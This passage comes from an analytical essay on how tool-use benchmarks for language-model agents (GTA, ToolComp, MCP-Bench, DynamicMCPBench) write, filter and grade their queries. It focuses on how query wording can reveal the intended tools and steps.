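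Writing more exemplars and expanding each one fewer times would help with both problems. Forty exemplars with four expansions each make 200 queries, including the exemplars, and could cover three times as many tool sets. This would take more expert time, because a good exemplar is the hardest part to write.

### Scores from 2024, and what they measured

In the first tests, in July 2024, GPT-4 had the highest answer accuracy at 46.59%, followed by GPT-4o at 41.52%. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus both scored a little over 23%, and the best model with downloadable weights, Qwen1.5-72B, scored 13.32%. These models are now old, so the figures are useful mainly for understanding the test.

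Wang and colleagues also ran a step-by-step mode, in which the model receives the first few steps of the reference chain and must predict the next one. GPT-4o chose the right tool 70.38% of the time and got the arguments right 35.19% of the time. Across the 16 models, argument accuracy predicted answer accuracy better than tool choice, following the required format or summarizing the results did. Wang and colleagues conclude that getting the arguments right was the main bottleneck.

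If so, many models failed at filling in a call rather than at working out which call to make, and GTA's low scores are weaker evidence about hidden tools than they seem. But argument accuracy and answer accuracy are less closely related than a correlation suggests. Qwen1.5-7B got almost no arguments right (0.18%) and still answered 10.56% of the queries, more than Llama-3-70B, which got 4.31% of its arguments right. Among the newer models that Wang and colleagues had added to the results by March 2025, QwQ-32B scored zero on arguments but 27.31% on answers, ahead of GPT-3.5. Either these models reached correct answers with calls that differed from the reference, or they needed fewer calls than the reference contains. Both explanations support the decision in MCP-Atlas not to score models against the reference chain.

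Accuracy on GTA also depends on the set-up around the model. *Multi-modal Agent Tuning* (2024) tested an agent built on a model that can process images, with a different collection of tools. The agent's accuracy rose from 43.59% to 52.56% as its training data grew from 6,000 to 20,000 examples. The higher accuracy exceeds GPT-4's on the same queries.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the wording. To do that, Wang and colleagues would have had to run each task twice, once as written and once with its tools and steps spelled out. If a model failed both versions, the wording wasn't the problem. The explicit versions would have taken little work to produce, because the team already had written steps for every query.

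### When GPT-4 asked for more information

In 24 of GPT-4's errors, the model asked the user for more information, and either the model or the wording of the queries could be at fault. The annotators had solved every query with the tools, so the information was available and the model didn't need to ask. But the annotators could see the images and had written steps in front of them, so their success is little evidence that the queries made clear where to find the information. For example, the vitamin C exemplar says "This kind fruit", which is easy to understand next to a photo of an orange. A model that reads only text has to realize that it can use the photo to identify the fruit, and the faulty grammar makes this harder.

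None of Llama-3-8B's 260 errors on the same benchmark was a request for information, but this is weak evidence that the queries were clear. Badly formatted arguments made up 45.4% of its errors and attempts to call several tools at once another 16.5%, so it may have failed before any unclear wording could matter. GPT-4's other errors are more informative. In 31 of the 62, it wrote down its thoughts but neither called a tool nor answered. A model that often stops before acting, even when it has no question to ask, probably has a problem that better wording wouldn't fix.

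The instructions to the model also contributed. They described two kinds of reply, a tool call and a final answer, and didn't mention that nobody would respond if the model asked a question. GPT-4 was a chat model, and asking questions is normal in a chat.

Most of the 24 requests therefore seem to come from a mismatch between the model's habits and the test, with the wording a smaller cause. An author who sees many such requests can easily check this by stating in the system prompt that the files contain everything necessary and that the user will not reply. If the model then solves the query, the wording was probably good enough. If it still fails, or if several unrelated models respond to the same query with a question, the author should reread the query.

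### GTA-2: longer tasks from real work

In April 2026 a partly new team extended the benchmark in *GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which kept the original queries as GTA-Atomic and added GTA-Workflow, a set of longer tasks that end in a finished product. Researchers still use GTA-Atomic. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), published in September, ran all 229 of its queries and included a condition in which the model sees all 14 tools. The average query needs between two and three tools, so about 12 of the 14 are distractors.

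According to the project's documentation, people constructed the original queries for controlled evaluation, whereas Wang and colleagues collected the new workflow tasks from two main sources and rewrote them, with people involved in the process. The subjects include data analysis, teaching, planning, marketing and design. Starting from work that somebody wanted done avoids the main weakness of exemplar expansion, which is that the tool set comes first. But rewriting brings back the risk of adding hints that the original task didn't have.

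The scoring also changed, because an open-ended product has no single correct answer. The evaluation divides each goal into checkpoints, which are smaller goals that can be verified separately, and focuses on the finished work instead of the next call. A model can therefore choose its own steps, which suits step-implicit queries.

The best models completed only 14.39% of the workflows, and leading models scored below 50% on the original queries. Both results date from April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. The gap between the two results doesn't measure the difficulty of hidden steps, because the workflows are longer and differ in their tools and scoring. The low scores on the original queries are more surprising, because GPT-4 had already reached 46.59% in 2024 and models had improved greatly by 2026. The software that connects the model to its tools may partly explain them.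 On the workflows, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that more advanced agent systems, such as Manus and OpenClaw, completed substantially more of the work.

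## ToolComp: a model expands the examples and people edit them

GTA's annotators wrote every new query themselves. In January 2025 the data company Scale AI instead had a language model write the queries and people correct them. The resulting benchmark, *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), has 485 queries in two subsets. The Enterprise subset has 287 queries and 11 tools: Google search, Wikipedia search, two weather tools, three stock-market tools, a calculator, the date, the computation service Wolfram Alpha, and a Python interpreter that runs code. The Chat subset has 198 queries and only two tools, Google search and Python.

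Every query had to have a final answer that a program could check and a solution that was a chain of dependent tool calls. Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)*, the leaderboard page for the larger subset, defines a dependent call as one whose input relies on an earlier tool's output. ToolBench's worked examples often lack such a chain.

### From exemplar to finished query

The team first wrote exemplars by hand. Each came with a "process", a first-person account of how its author had thought of it.

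A language model then wrote new queries in batches. For each batch, the team inserted randomly drawn examples and tools into a fixed set of instructions. Each query had to be a couple of sentences long, suit someone in a given school grade, require all the tools in a dependent chain, and have one easily checked answer. It could not name the tools or include phrases like "Use the ... tool".

Next, the team filtered the queries by reading them and labeling each one Good, Too Simple or Nonsensical, with a reason. GPT-4 Turbo used these labeled queries as examples to classify more, and the team corrected its labels. The team also gave rejected queries to the generating model as examples of what to avoid. After three rounds, Nath and colleagues found only minor mistakes in the remaining queries.

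Finally, annotators edited the queries for complexity, clarity and ambiguity. A query was complex enough if it took two or more tool calls to answer, and unambiguous if it had only one possible correct answer. Nath and colleagues report no instruction to the annotators about naming tools, so the ban seems to have applied only to the model:

| Requirement | Generating model | Filter | Human editors |
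|---|---|---|---|
| Several tool calls | must need all the tools supplied | rejects "Too Simple" | at least two calls |
| Calls depend on one another | yes | no label for it | not mentioned |
| One correct answer | yes | no label for it | yes |
| Tools not named | yes | no label for it | not mentioned |
| Steps not listed | not mentioned | no label for it | not mentioned |

An editor would probably have removed "use Google search" without being told to. The last row is more worrying, because a query that lists its steps can sound natural, and nobody in the process was assigned to check for this.

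The evidence that the queries need several calls is firmer, because people checked a solution to every query. FireFunction-V1, a model built for tool use, wrote a plan and then made one call at a time, and annotators corrected any bad plan or step before the model continued. According to Nath and colleagues, about 85% of the queries require at least three calls and about 20% require seven or more, whereas GTA's reference chains average 2.4. The queries may not strictly require that many, because annotators accepted any reasonable step toward the answer, and a better solution might skip some of those calls.

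### What the queries give away

Nath and colleagues print an exemplar and two finished queries, but they don't show any query before and after editing, so readers can't see which hints the editors removed. They planned to keep the full set private until a model scored above 85% or 2026 ended, to keep the queries out of training data.

In the exemplar, a user wonders whether eating meat is correlated with heart problems. The user tells the model to find national figures on how much meat people eat and how often they have heart attacks. It must then "run a linear regression" that predicts the second figure from the first, and report the correlation and the slope. The exemplar names no tools, as required, but it gives both steps in order. With the Chat tools, "find" can only mean Google search and "run a linear regression" almost certainly means Python. The Enterprise set leaves slightly more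 choice, because Wolfram Alpha also does calculations.

The process attached to this exemplar shows how the leak happened. Its author decides to write a query that needs Google search, then adds a regression "since it requires a python interpreter". A model that imitates this process will also pick a tool first and then write a clause that needs it, as ToolBench's generator did.

One of the finished queries is much better. It describes a two-inch cube and asks, "How many of these boxes can you fit into the biggest U-Haul truck", specifying the biggest truck as of 2024. The query doesn't mention looking anything up, so the model has to infer that it needs the truck's interior dimensions, search for them, and calculate the answer.

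The other finished query asks what Japan's population will be in ten years if nobody enters or leaves. It lists the facts to look up, which are the 2023 birth rate, death rate and population, and leaves the model to work out only the calculation. FireFunction-V1 still planned to calculate before searching, and an annotator had to reverse the order, so a hint that looks obvious to a person may not be enough for a weak model.

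If a query writer cut the list of facts and asked only how many people will live in Japan in ten years, assuming nobody moves, a model could reasonably account for the age of the population and get a different number. Here, hiding the steps conflicts with ruling out other answers, because the easiest way to rule them out is to prescribe a method. ToolComp's editors had instructions to remove ambiguity and, as far as Nath and colleagues report, none to hide the steps, so their edits may well have made some queries more explicit.

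It helps to specify the result instead of the procedure. "As of 2024" makes the truck question more precise without revealing a step, whereas "run a linear regression" is a step. The meat exemplar could be rewritten as "Do countries that eat more meat have more heart attacks? Give me the Pearson correlation, and tell me how many extra heart attacks per person go with each extra kilogram of meat per person." This invented version still asks for the slope and makes clear which variable depends on which, but the user no longer dictates the order of work. "Pearson correlation" still points to a calculation, but it has to stay because other kinds of correlation would give different numbers.

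Either version would need more work before use in a test. According to the process, fixing the units leaves only one possible answer, but the exemplar doesn't specify a year or a source, and health statistics differ between sources. ToolComp's Google tool also returns only short snippets, so collecting two figures for every country would be extremely laborious.

### One correct answer, give or take 10%

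Facts from the web vary, so an exact match is often too strict. For the main scores, GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with the reference, and its instructions allowed numbers to differ by up to 10%. This is sensible for the truck, since two websites may give slightly different dimensions.

The allowed error makes the test nearly worthless for the Japan query. The reference answer is 118,408,275. FireFunction-V1 used a wrong growth rate, with the population rising instead of falling, and got about 125.85 million. An annotator marked the step as incorrect, but the result would pass because it is only 6.3% above the reference. The 2023 population of 124.62 million, which is 5.2% too high and requires no calculation, would also pass.

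The remedy is to ask for the quantity the planning produces. If the query asked how many fewer people Japan will have, the reference answer would be about 6.2 million. A model that skipped the calculation or got the direction wrong would fail by a wide margin, and small differences between sources would still have little effect on grading.

### What a model adds and what it repeats

The model's clearest contribution is volume. For a separate training set, Nath and colleagues generated 75,000 queries in much the same way, far more than annotators could write. The model also makes it easy to vary the topics. The finished benchmark covers subjects including geography, finance, history, physics, chemistry, astronomy and architecture, and changing the school grade or which exemplars are used takes no effort.

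Random selection also gives more varied tool combinations than GTA's 13 tool sets, since eleven tools allow 55 pairs and 165 sets of three. But some combinations have no natural use. A model that must combine historical weather with a stock-symbol search will still write a query, and this is probably one source of the queries labeled Nonsensical. The Chat subset has no such variety because its only pair is search and Python.

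A model varies the form of the examples least. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a model shown a few examples can mimic their patterns, which improves quality but risks repetition. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that generated data tends to lack diversity even when people wrote the starting material. If several of ToolComp's examples have the form "find these figures, then calculate this", many of the new queries probably do too, whatever their subject.

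Generated queries also tend to use the same famous names. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) give the example of stock tickers, the short codes for listed companies. Without special measures, a generated dataset is likely to contain only popular tickers such as Apple's AAPL. The researchers suspect that models have memorized the popular tickers and would need a search tool for the rest.

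If they are right, a famous name can remove a step from the task. ToolComp's Enterprise set has a tool for finding a company's ticker, and a question about Apple's share price doesn't really need it. Nath and colleagues knew of this problem, and when GPT-4o corrected solutions for the training set, they instructed it not to use a ticker from memory without first looking it up. That puts the lookup in the reference chain even though the question doesn't require it. Asking about an obscure company would make the lookup necessary.

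Greenstein and colleagues build variety into generation. Their program prompts a model for several candidates that differ from the existing queries, measures how much each would add to the diversity of the set, keeps the best valid ones and revises its instructions for the next round. It chooses the values in the calls in a similar way. When they varied the values for every call in a multi-step task, implausible combinations became too common, so they now vary them for only one call per task. *S³-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to search, uses a simpler method. It shuffles the exemplars, instructs the generator to move away from the original question, and discards new questions that are too similar to it. Nath and colleagues also shuffled exemplars for ToolComp, but they don't mention a check for near-copies.

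A human editor can't fully replace such a check. Someone who reads queries one at a time can notice a listed step, a famous ticker or a forced combination of tools, but has to compare the whole set to notice that many queries share the same structure. People who expand exemplars by hand also repeat themselves, but they can remember what they wrote recently.

### What the later reviews could find

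Nath and colleagues don't report how many queries the filter rejected or how many the annotators changed. The closest figure comes from the training set. Human editing was too expensive there, so the team kept a query only if GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B all reached the same answer. Of the 75,000 initial queries, between 14% and 16% ended up in the training set; the paper gives both 10,342 and 11,654 as the final number. The team also dropped queries when a model's solution never reached an answer, so this figure doesn't reflect disagreement alone.

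They found agreement to be a good sign that a query was clear and sensible. That may be enough for training data. Filtering test queries by agreement would create the same bias as MCP-Flow's tool-choice filter, because queries that spell out their steps would be among the most likely to pass.

The team reviewed the benchmark itself differently. They inspected every item, redid the ambiguous or wrong ones, and checked the whole set again with three trusted annotators. They then ran four models and re-examined the items on which every model disagreed with the reference answer. This is an efficient way to find wrong references, because an item that no model solves is either very hard or broken. But leaked steps make a query easier, so the worst leaks are likely to be in items that every model solves, which the last check did not cover. An author who has already run several models can read those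 items too with little extra work.

### Scores up to July 2025

In the paper, OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest overall accuracy, 61.83%, though several other models were within the margin of error. The 16 models averaged 50.5% on Enterprise and 41.1% on Chat. Chat was harder even though it has only two tools, which suggests that choosing among tools was not the main difficulty. The comparison doesn't isolate the number of tools, however, because the queries also differ and a specialized weather or stock tool can return in one call what might otherwise take several searches.

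Nath and colleagues also tested planning more directly. They showed each model a flawed plan from FireFunction-V1 beside the annotator's correction and asked which was better. Guessing would score 50%, the models averaged 66%, and o1-preview scored 82%. Recognizing a good plan is easier than writing one, especially when the alternative is circular, as the rejected plan for the Japan query was. But the method separates planning errors from errors in the tool calls, which grading only the final answer cannot do.

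On the Enterprise leaderboard, which Scale AI last updated on July 23, 2025, the December 2024 version of o1 leads with 70.14%. On Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)*, an undated page now filed under "Legacy", o3-mini leads with 63.45%. Neither page lists a model dated later than February 2025, so even the newest scores don't show how hard ToolComp would be for current models.

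## MCP-Bench and DynamicMCPBench: rewriting an explicit task

ToolComp's generator had to invent a task and hide its tools at the same time. *MCP-Bench*, released by Accenture and UC Berkeley in August 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, separates the two jobs. In its method, called fuzzy rewriting, a language model writes an explicit task and then turns it into a conversational request that leaves out the tools and steps. The model under test sees only the conversational version, and the explicit one remains available for grading.

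### From a chain of tools to a chatty request

The benchmark has 28 MCP servers with 250 tools between them, for subjects such as finance, travel, medicine and mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini produced the tasks in four steps:

1. It read the tool descriptions of one, two or three servers and looked for chains in which one tool's output can serve as another's input. It could also invent a connection, such as a result that decides which tool to use next.
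2. It wrote one explicit task that depends on those chains, uses every server and contains all the necessary data. Phrases like "user-specified" were off limits, and so were files and databases that the tools can't reach.
3. It scored the task out of 10 for solvability and usefulness. The team kept tasks that got at least 9.0 for solvability and 5.0 for usefulness.
4. It rewrote the surviving tasks as fuzzy requests.

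Of the 104 finished tasks, 56 need one server, 30 need two and 18 need three. During the test, the model also gets ten distractor servers, which add more than 100 tools. Yehudai, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) also start from tool sequences, because they think tasks written first in words cover only a narrow range of tool use.

The usefulness threshold of 5 is low, since the filter's scale defines that score as "limited practical value, mostly academic exercise". The instructions for writing the task also call for maximum complexity and a massive number of tool calls, which most everyday errands don't require.

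The instructions for the rewriting are the most detailed of any benchmark so far. They ban tool names, server and platform names, lists, step-by-step instructions and formal verbs such as "perform" and "execute". The request should begin with the user's situation, include some uncertainty and present the need as a story. Three pairs of examples show the model what to do:

| Explicit | Rewritten |
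|---|---|
| "Search for recent papers on CRISPR and summarize the key findings" | "What's the latest buzz around CRISPR?", from someone preparing a presentation |
| "Calculate the thermal efficiency and optimize the heat exchanger parameters" | the temperatures and flow rate, and a complaint that the exchanger seems inefficient |
| "I need to analyze financial metrics for AAPL, GOOGL, and MSFT" | "Which one would you say looks strongest right now?" |

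These rewrites delete the tool names and replace the procedure with the reason for it, so the wording of the tool descriptions tends to disappear too. Someone who complains about a heat exchanger hasn't asked for a calculation, so the model has to infer that one is needed. But the CRISPR rewrite also changes the task, because news articles would answer a question about the latest buzz, while the explicit version requires papers.

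The prompt calls for exact values only where they are necessary, as in calculations and identifiers, and suggests phrases like "around 150 or so" elsewhere. In fields that depend on precise inputs, such as scientific computing and unit conversion, the rewriting should preserve every number. An author would do better to keep exact values everywhere, because a vague number doesn't hide a tool or a step and can make two different answers equally reasonable.

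Another weakness of the prompt template is that it gives the rewriting model the explicit task and the number of available tools, but not the tools' names or descriptions. The model can remove a tool name that it recognizes in the task, but it cannot detect when an ordinary word in its request is also the name of a tool.

### What the filter and the reviewers checked

According to the paper, the automatic filter runs before the rewriting, so it doesn't test the text that the model receives. A rewrite that loses a necessary date or amount would still get through. But the published filter prompt has a slot for the fuzzy version next to the explicit one, so the team may sometimes have rewritten the task before filtering it. In that case, one score covers both texts, and a clear explicit version could make up for an unclear fuzzy one.

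The filter would not catch leaks in either order because, like MCP-Flow's quality score, it has no criterion for them. Leaks may even raise a task's score, since the highest solvability score requires "clear success criteria".

People also checked whether the tasks were realistic, whether a model could carry them out, and whether the analysis of the tool chains was reasonable. These criteria don't include whether a task reveals its tools or steps. The team doesn't report how many tasks the inspectors rejected or changed.

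### The melanoma query

The main example in *MCP-Bench* comes from a user who wants to know why melanoma patients with a mutation called BRAF V600E so often become resistant to treatment. The query names no tool. It does contain six bullet points, and most of them lead straight to a tool:

| What the bullet asks for | Where it points |
|---|---|
| how common the mutation is, and what ClinVar says about it | `variant_searcher`, `variant_getter` |
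| the five most influential recent papers on resistance to two drugs | `article_searcher`, `search_pubmed` and similar tools |
| Phase 2 or 3 trials that are recruiting patients | `trial_searcher` |
| the molecular mechanisms of resistance | the article tools again |
| the ten latest FDA reports of serious side effects | no obvious tool |
| functional annotations for the mutation | `variant_getter` |

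The bullets divide the work for the model. It doesn't have to realize that a question about resistance calls for clinical trials as well as papers, because the user has listed both. The bullets reveal little about order, because no bullet depends on another's result. The model still has to choose between overlapping tools, since both servers can search PubMed, a database of medical papers. It also has to search for a trial or paper before it can fetch the details.

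A different problem with the side-effect bullet is that the tools may not be able to satisfy it. The paper lists 21 useful tools for this task, none of them specifically for side-effect reports. The general-purpose `fetch` might retrieve the reports, but it needs an identifier. A solvability filter that reads descriptions can easily miss this sort of gap, whereas an attempt to solve the task would expose it.

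A less explicit, invented version could be: "My melanoma patients with BRAF V600E keep becoming resistant to vemurafenib. Why does that happen, and what could we try next?" The model now has to decide that recent papers and open trials are relevant. But the user no longer asks for side effects or exactly five papers, so a grader can't require them. Hiding the sub-tasks removes some requirements, so the reference has to change with the query.

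### Chatty wording can still list the steps

The rewriting prompt banned lists, but three of the nine queries in the paper have bullet points. Others list their steps in prose. In one, a student is preparing a short piece on ancient Egyptian furniture and wants help with its Wikipedia article. The requests match the Wikipedia server's tools one by one, in this order:

| Phrase in the query | Tool |
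|---|---|
| "grab the article summary" | `get_summary` |
| "pull out the top five insights" | `extract_key_facts` |
| "boil down the 'Construction and materials' bit" | `summarize_article_section` |
| "a handful of related topics" | `get_related_topics` |

Like query (b) in the umbrella example, this query still lays out the plan, though the rewriting made its tone friendlier. "Grab" and "boil down" sound natural, but someone who hadn't seen the tools would be unlikely to ask for these four things in a row.

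A query about an investment portfolio even includes a tool name. The user mentions the determinant of a matrix, and one of the tools is called `determinant`. The rewriting model had no reason to avoid the word, since it is the correct mathematical term, especially without seeing the list of tools. The query then prescribes eigenvalues, a choice between two kinds of inverse and a projection, in that order, and specifies when to use each inverse.

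The method works much better for a user who needs software to sort news articles. The user wants the best open-source model for "that 4-category news dataset" and asks whether a paper from the last three months beats it by at least five percentage points. The query doesn't name any of the three servers (Hugging Face, Paper Search and Wikipedia). The model being tested probably has to recognize the dataset as AG News before it can search for anything. It then has to find a score to compare the papers with before it can judge them, and the query keeps the exact margin, so the comparison can be checked. Only the Wikipedia part is weak, because the user wants an explanation of a standard statistic that most models can explain without looking it up.

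Six of the nine queries end with the same two sentences asking for concrete data and verifiable sources. The prompt included an instruction to work this request into the conversation, so a program may have added the identical sentences later. The model can tell from them that it should look things up instead of answering from memory, but not which tool to use, so the hint is harmless in a test of tool choice.

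### When a source belongs in the query

Under the rewriting prompt's rule, the melanoma query should not name ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their links to disease, or the FDA, the US drug regulator. However, removing both names would not necessarily improve the query.

A query should name a source if the right answer depends on it. Databases can classify the same mutation differently, so asking whether a mutation is harmful may not have a definite answer unless the query names a database, such as ClinVar. Naming ClinVar doesn't give away the tool, because none of the listed tools has "ClinVar" in its name and the model still has to find out which one returns ClinVar's data. It is less clear whether the query should name the FDA. The user wants official reports of side effects, and if only one tool offers them, the query could leave out the agency without becoming ambiguous.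 Leaving it out would be better if that tool had "fda" in its name.

The mention of Wikipedia in the furniture query is a leak, because it identifies the server and the student could get the same background from any good encyclopedia. The query also names the Metropolitan Museum, which identifies another server, but the student's assignment is about an object in that museum, so an author can't hide the source without changing the task.

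Technical terms raise the same question. In another query, a doctor wants a "Cockcroft-Gault estimate" of a patient's kidney function, and the tool is called `crcl_cockcroft_gault`. Doctors do name the formula, with good reason, because different kidney formulas give different numbers. Deleting the term would make the query underspecified, but keeping it leaves the model no choice of tool. The query can avoid both problems by asking about a decision that depends on the estimate. The paper describes this formula as the one for drug dosing, so the doctor could ask whether the patient can safely take the usual dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. The model would then have to work out which formula applies.

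### Grading against a text the model never saw

A program checks whether each call uses an existing tool, has arguments in the right format and runs without an error, and o4-mini judges everything else. The judge is given the fuzzy query, the explicit task, the analysis of the tool chains, the tested model's answer and a summary of that model's calls. MCP-Bench instructs the judge to score task completion and tool selection against the explicit task, not the fuzzy query.

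Grading against the explicit task makes sense because a casual request is hard to grade. One judge might require debt figures in an answer about the "strongest" company, while another might accept share prices. The explicit task records what the user supposedly wanted, so every model is held to the same standard, and the judge can give partial credit by counting how many requirements a model has met. The judge is still told that a different reading of the fuzzy query may be valid.

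A model can lose points for not meeting a requirement it was never given, and the prompts make this likely. Every explicit task has to define an output format, but the rewriting prompt has no instruction to keep that format and bans anything that looks like a structured task description. The judge then has to count missing JSON, a structured text format, as a failure if the task explicitly requires it.

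The team's analysis of GPT-5's planning failures on single-server tasks suggests that this happened. About 8.6% of the failures are in a category that includes answers without the required JSON structure, and another 21.5% are in one that includes skipping required tools and "replacing mandated tools with inappropriate ones". A fuzzy query isn't supposed to mandate any tools. Some of these penalties may still be fair, because a query can itself ask for JSON, as one published query does. The paper doesn't report how many of the violated requirements were in the text that GPT-5 received.

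An author can avoid most of this before running any model by checking, for each requirement in the explicit task, whether the fuzzy query states it or a sensible person would infer it. If a requirement fails both tests, the author can either put it back in the query or remove it from the grading reference. In the CRISPR example, the author would either ask for recent studies in the query or accept news reports when grading.

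The evidence for the judge's reliability is modest. Three annotators rated their agreement with its scores on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (fully agree). The average was 1.43, compared with 1.09 without the detailed scoring rubric. The 50 tasks in this check came from only two servers, one for web search and one for time, so they were probably simpler than most in the benchmark. The check also doesn't show whether the annotators would have excused a model for missing an unstated requirement.

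### The scores from 2025

MCP-Bench tested 20 models, all of them now old. GPT-5 scored highest overall (0.749), followed by o3 (0.715) and gpt-oss-120b (0.692), and Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest (0.428). At least 96% of every model's calls used a tool that existed, so even weak models rarely invented tools.

These overall scores are inflated because one of the four parts they average is a set of automatic checks on names, formats and errors, on which even Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.92. Without that part, GPT-5 would score about 0.67 and Llama 3.1 8B about 0.26. However, the judge was told to grade harshly. Its instructions set a default score of 4 or 5 out of 10, and a single redundant call kept work from counting as perfect. The absolute scores are therefore a poor measure of how useful the answers would have been.

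The team concludes that the models differed most in planning. Their results support this only in part:

| Judged quality | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 0.261 | 0.677 | 0.416 | 2.6 |
| Backing claims with tool results | 0.295 | 0.828 | 0.533 | 2.8 |
| Choosing suitable tools | 0.352 | 0.767 | 0.415 | 2.2 |
| Getting parameters right | 0.310 | 0.749 | 0.439 | 2.4 |
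| Respecting dependencies | 0.221 | 0.649 | 0.428 | 2.9 |
| Working in parallel without waste | 0.141 | 0.359 | 0.218 | 2.5 |

The last two rows are the planning scores. The ratio between the best and worst models' scores is largest for respecting dependencies, but the absolute difference is largest for backing claims with tool results. A model can plan the right steps and still get a low planning score because it repeats calls or fails to run them in parallel. These two problems made up 36.6% of GPT-5's planning failures.

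As with GTA, none of these figures isolates the effect of the wording, although the team already had explicit versions of all 104 tasks for comparison. GPT-5 made an average of 79 tool calls per task, which may simply mean that the tasks are long.

### DynamicMCPBench: write the query after solving the task

MCP-Bench relies largely on a model's judgment that a task is solvable, though the model hasn't attempted it. In *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, July 2026), a model solves the task before another writes the query from the recording. First, one model reads the tools of one or more servers and proposes a goal. Another, the explorer, pursues it on the real servers for up to 12 turns. If the explorer succeeds, a model from a different family, the distiller, receives the goal and the successful calls with their arguments and excerpts of their results. The distiller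 writes the query and a list of checkpoints, which are the effects that any solution must produce.

A checkpoint can require a successful call to a certain tool, sometimes with certain arguments, or a certain value in the results. The distiller can also forbid actions, such as deleting a file, and require one effect to come before another. A program then tests the recorded run against these checkpoints, and the task should be discarded if its own solution fails.

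This order has a clear advantage because a working solution exists before the query does. But the goal still comes from a list of tools, as in ToolBench, so it may be artificial in the same way. The distiller also writes the query with access to the solution, so the query can easily end up describing the solution instead of the user's problem.

The distiller has to "strip explicit tool names" but preserve paths, file names, URLs and identifiers. Keeping these facts is usually right, since a query without them may be underspecified. But the rule is too broad, because a recorded run also contains facts that the explorer had to find. If an explorer solved the umbrella task, its record would contain the dentist's address from the calendar and the coordinates from `geocode_address`. A distiller that kept the coordinates in the query would remove two of the task's three steps, even if the query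 named no tools.

A program can easily detect this mistake from the recording by checking whether each identifier in the query was in the original goal or first appeared in a tool's result. If it first appeared in a result, the explorer discovered it, and the model under test should have to discover it too. Kamiński and colleagues don't describe such a check. In their largest generation run, a quality check rejected about a quarter of the drafts for reasons that included "baked-in failure modes", so details of a particular run did sometimes end up in a task.

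### A query that reveals three tools and omits two requirements

The paper's worked example asks for a comparison of the "financial health and recent performance" of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The query then specifies the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and one year of price history. The explorer called `get_tickers_info`, `get_earnings` and `download`, in the same order, and the set includes `get_price_history` as an alternative to `download`. The query contains none of the exact tool names, but it contains most of the words in them.

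After those calls, the explorer also fetched each company's yearly balance sheet and income statement. Both became checkpoints, although the query mentions neither. Someone assessing financial health might well look at a balance sheet, but a model could reasonably use quarterly statements instead, or stop after fetching the three things the user listed, and it would fail. MCP-Bench's explicit task has the same problem, but it is worse here because a program applies the checkpoints without judgment and one miss fails the attempt.

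The example also departs from the benchmark's own principles. Kamiński and colleagues say they never grade the final answer, but the last checkpoint searches the model's final message for words such as "fundamentals" and "balance sheet". A good answer that covered debts and assets without using such words would fail.

The researchers are more positive, based on their audit of 100 tasks by hand. They found that 261 of 264 tool checkpoints came from a successful call, and that all 261 were necessary for the goal. But they did the audit themselves and knew what they were looking at, and it is easier to judge a checkpoint necessary after seeing the explorer's solution. Someone who had seen only the query could better judge whether it asks for a yearly balance sheet.

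### Sets of equivalent tools

Two tools can often do the same job, so a checkpoint can list several tools, called an equivalence set, and accept any of them. In the worked example, the equivalence set for the price history contains `download` and `get_price_history`. Equivalence sets avoid some of the unfairness of scoring against a single reference chain.

Only 15.5% of the 4,651 tool checkpoints in the full collection of 1,845 tasks accept more than one tool. The rest may have no alternative, or the distiller may have missed one. In the audit, all 67 listed alternatives were equivalent, but nobody measured how many equivalents were missing. Missing equivalents matter more for fairness, because a correct solution that uses one fails.

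Results on live servers change, so the benchmark replays the results from the recorded run, which limits the sets further. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded runs on the live servers, only 33% of the completed calls returned the same result, and nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. Replay gives every model the same data, but a call that the explorer never made returns an error unless it is close enough to a recorded call. The explorer in the example used `download`, so a model that chose `get_price_history` would apparently get an error, even though the checkpoint lists that tool as equally good.

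An author who combines recorded runs with equivalence sets should therefore also record a result for every tool in each set. This takes a few more calls while the servers are available, and it reveals listed alternatives that don't return the same information.

### What the tests found

Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks, 50 from each of 15 categories. A task counted as solved only if a model passed it on all three attempts. Qwen3.7-Max did best with 51.2%, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. The Anthropic and OpenAI models were small, Claude Haiku 4.5 (41.1%) and GPT-5.4 mini (25.7%), so these results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

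The scoring fails many good solutions, so the scores also don't show that half the tasks are too hard. Annotators reviewed the results of Qwen3.6-35B, the best model the researchers ran on their own hardware. They confirmed 95% of the passes, but they would also have passed 230 of the 461 results that the program failed. They put the model's success rate at 74%, compared with the program's 53%. Kamiński and colleagues rightly call their scores lower bounds, but the failures are hard to use for studying where models go wrong when half of them are questionable.

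For 104 of the 750 tested tasks, even the task's own recorded solution fails. The check against the recorded run was added after part of the collection existed. Leaving these tasks out raises every model's score by about six points and doesn't change the ranking.

Success fell as the tool chain got longer, from 39% for one or two tools to 23% for three or four and 13% for five or more. Longer chains require more planning, but they also tend to have more checkpoints, and a strict program can reject a valid solution at each one. If each checkpoint wrongly failed 5% of good attempts, a task with two checkpoints would lose about 10% of them and a task with six about 26%. The actual drop is much larger, so length probably makes the tasks harder, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

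Surprisingly, changing the type of distractor made little difference. Each model normally saw the tools it needed plus eight others, half of which had the same name as a needed tool but belonged to a different server. On a subset of 350 tasks, two models scored between 55% and 61% whether the distractors were random or chosen to be as similar as possible. MCPAgentBench, by contrast, found that confusable distractors cause most of the difficulty. One possible reason is that these queries identify the right tool so clearly that models don't confuse it with similar ones. In one category, for example, several servers offer the same tool, so the query has to name the intended server to avoid ambiguity. That is a fair use of a server's name, but it also makes the distractors easy to rule out.

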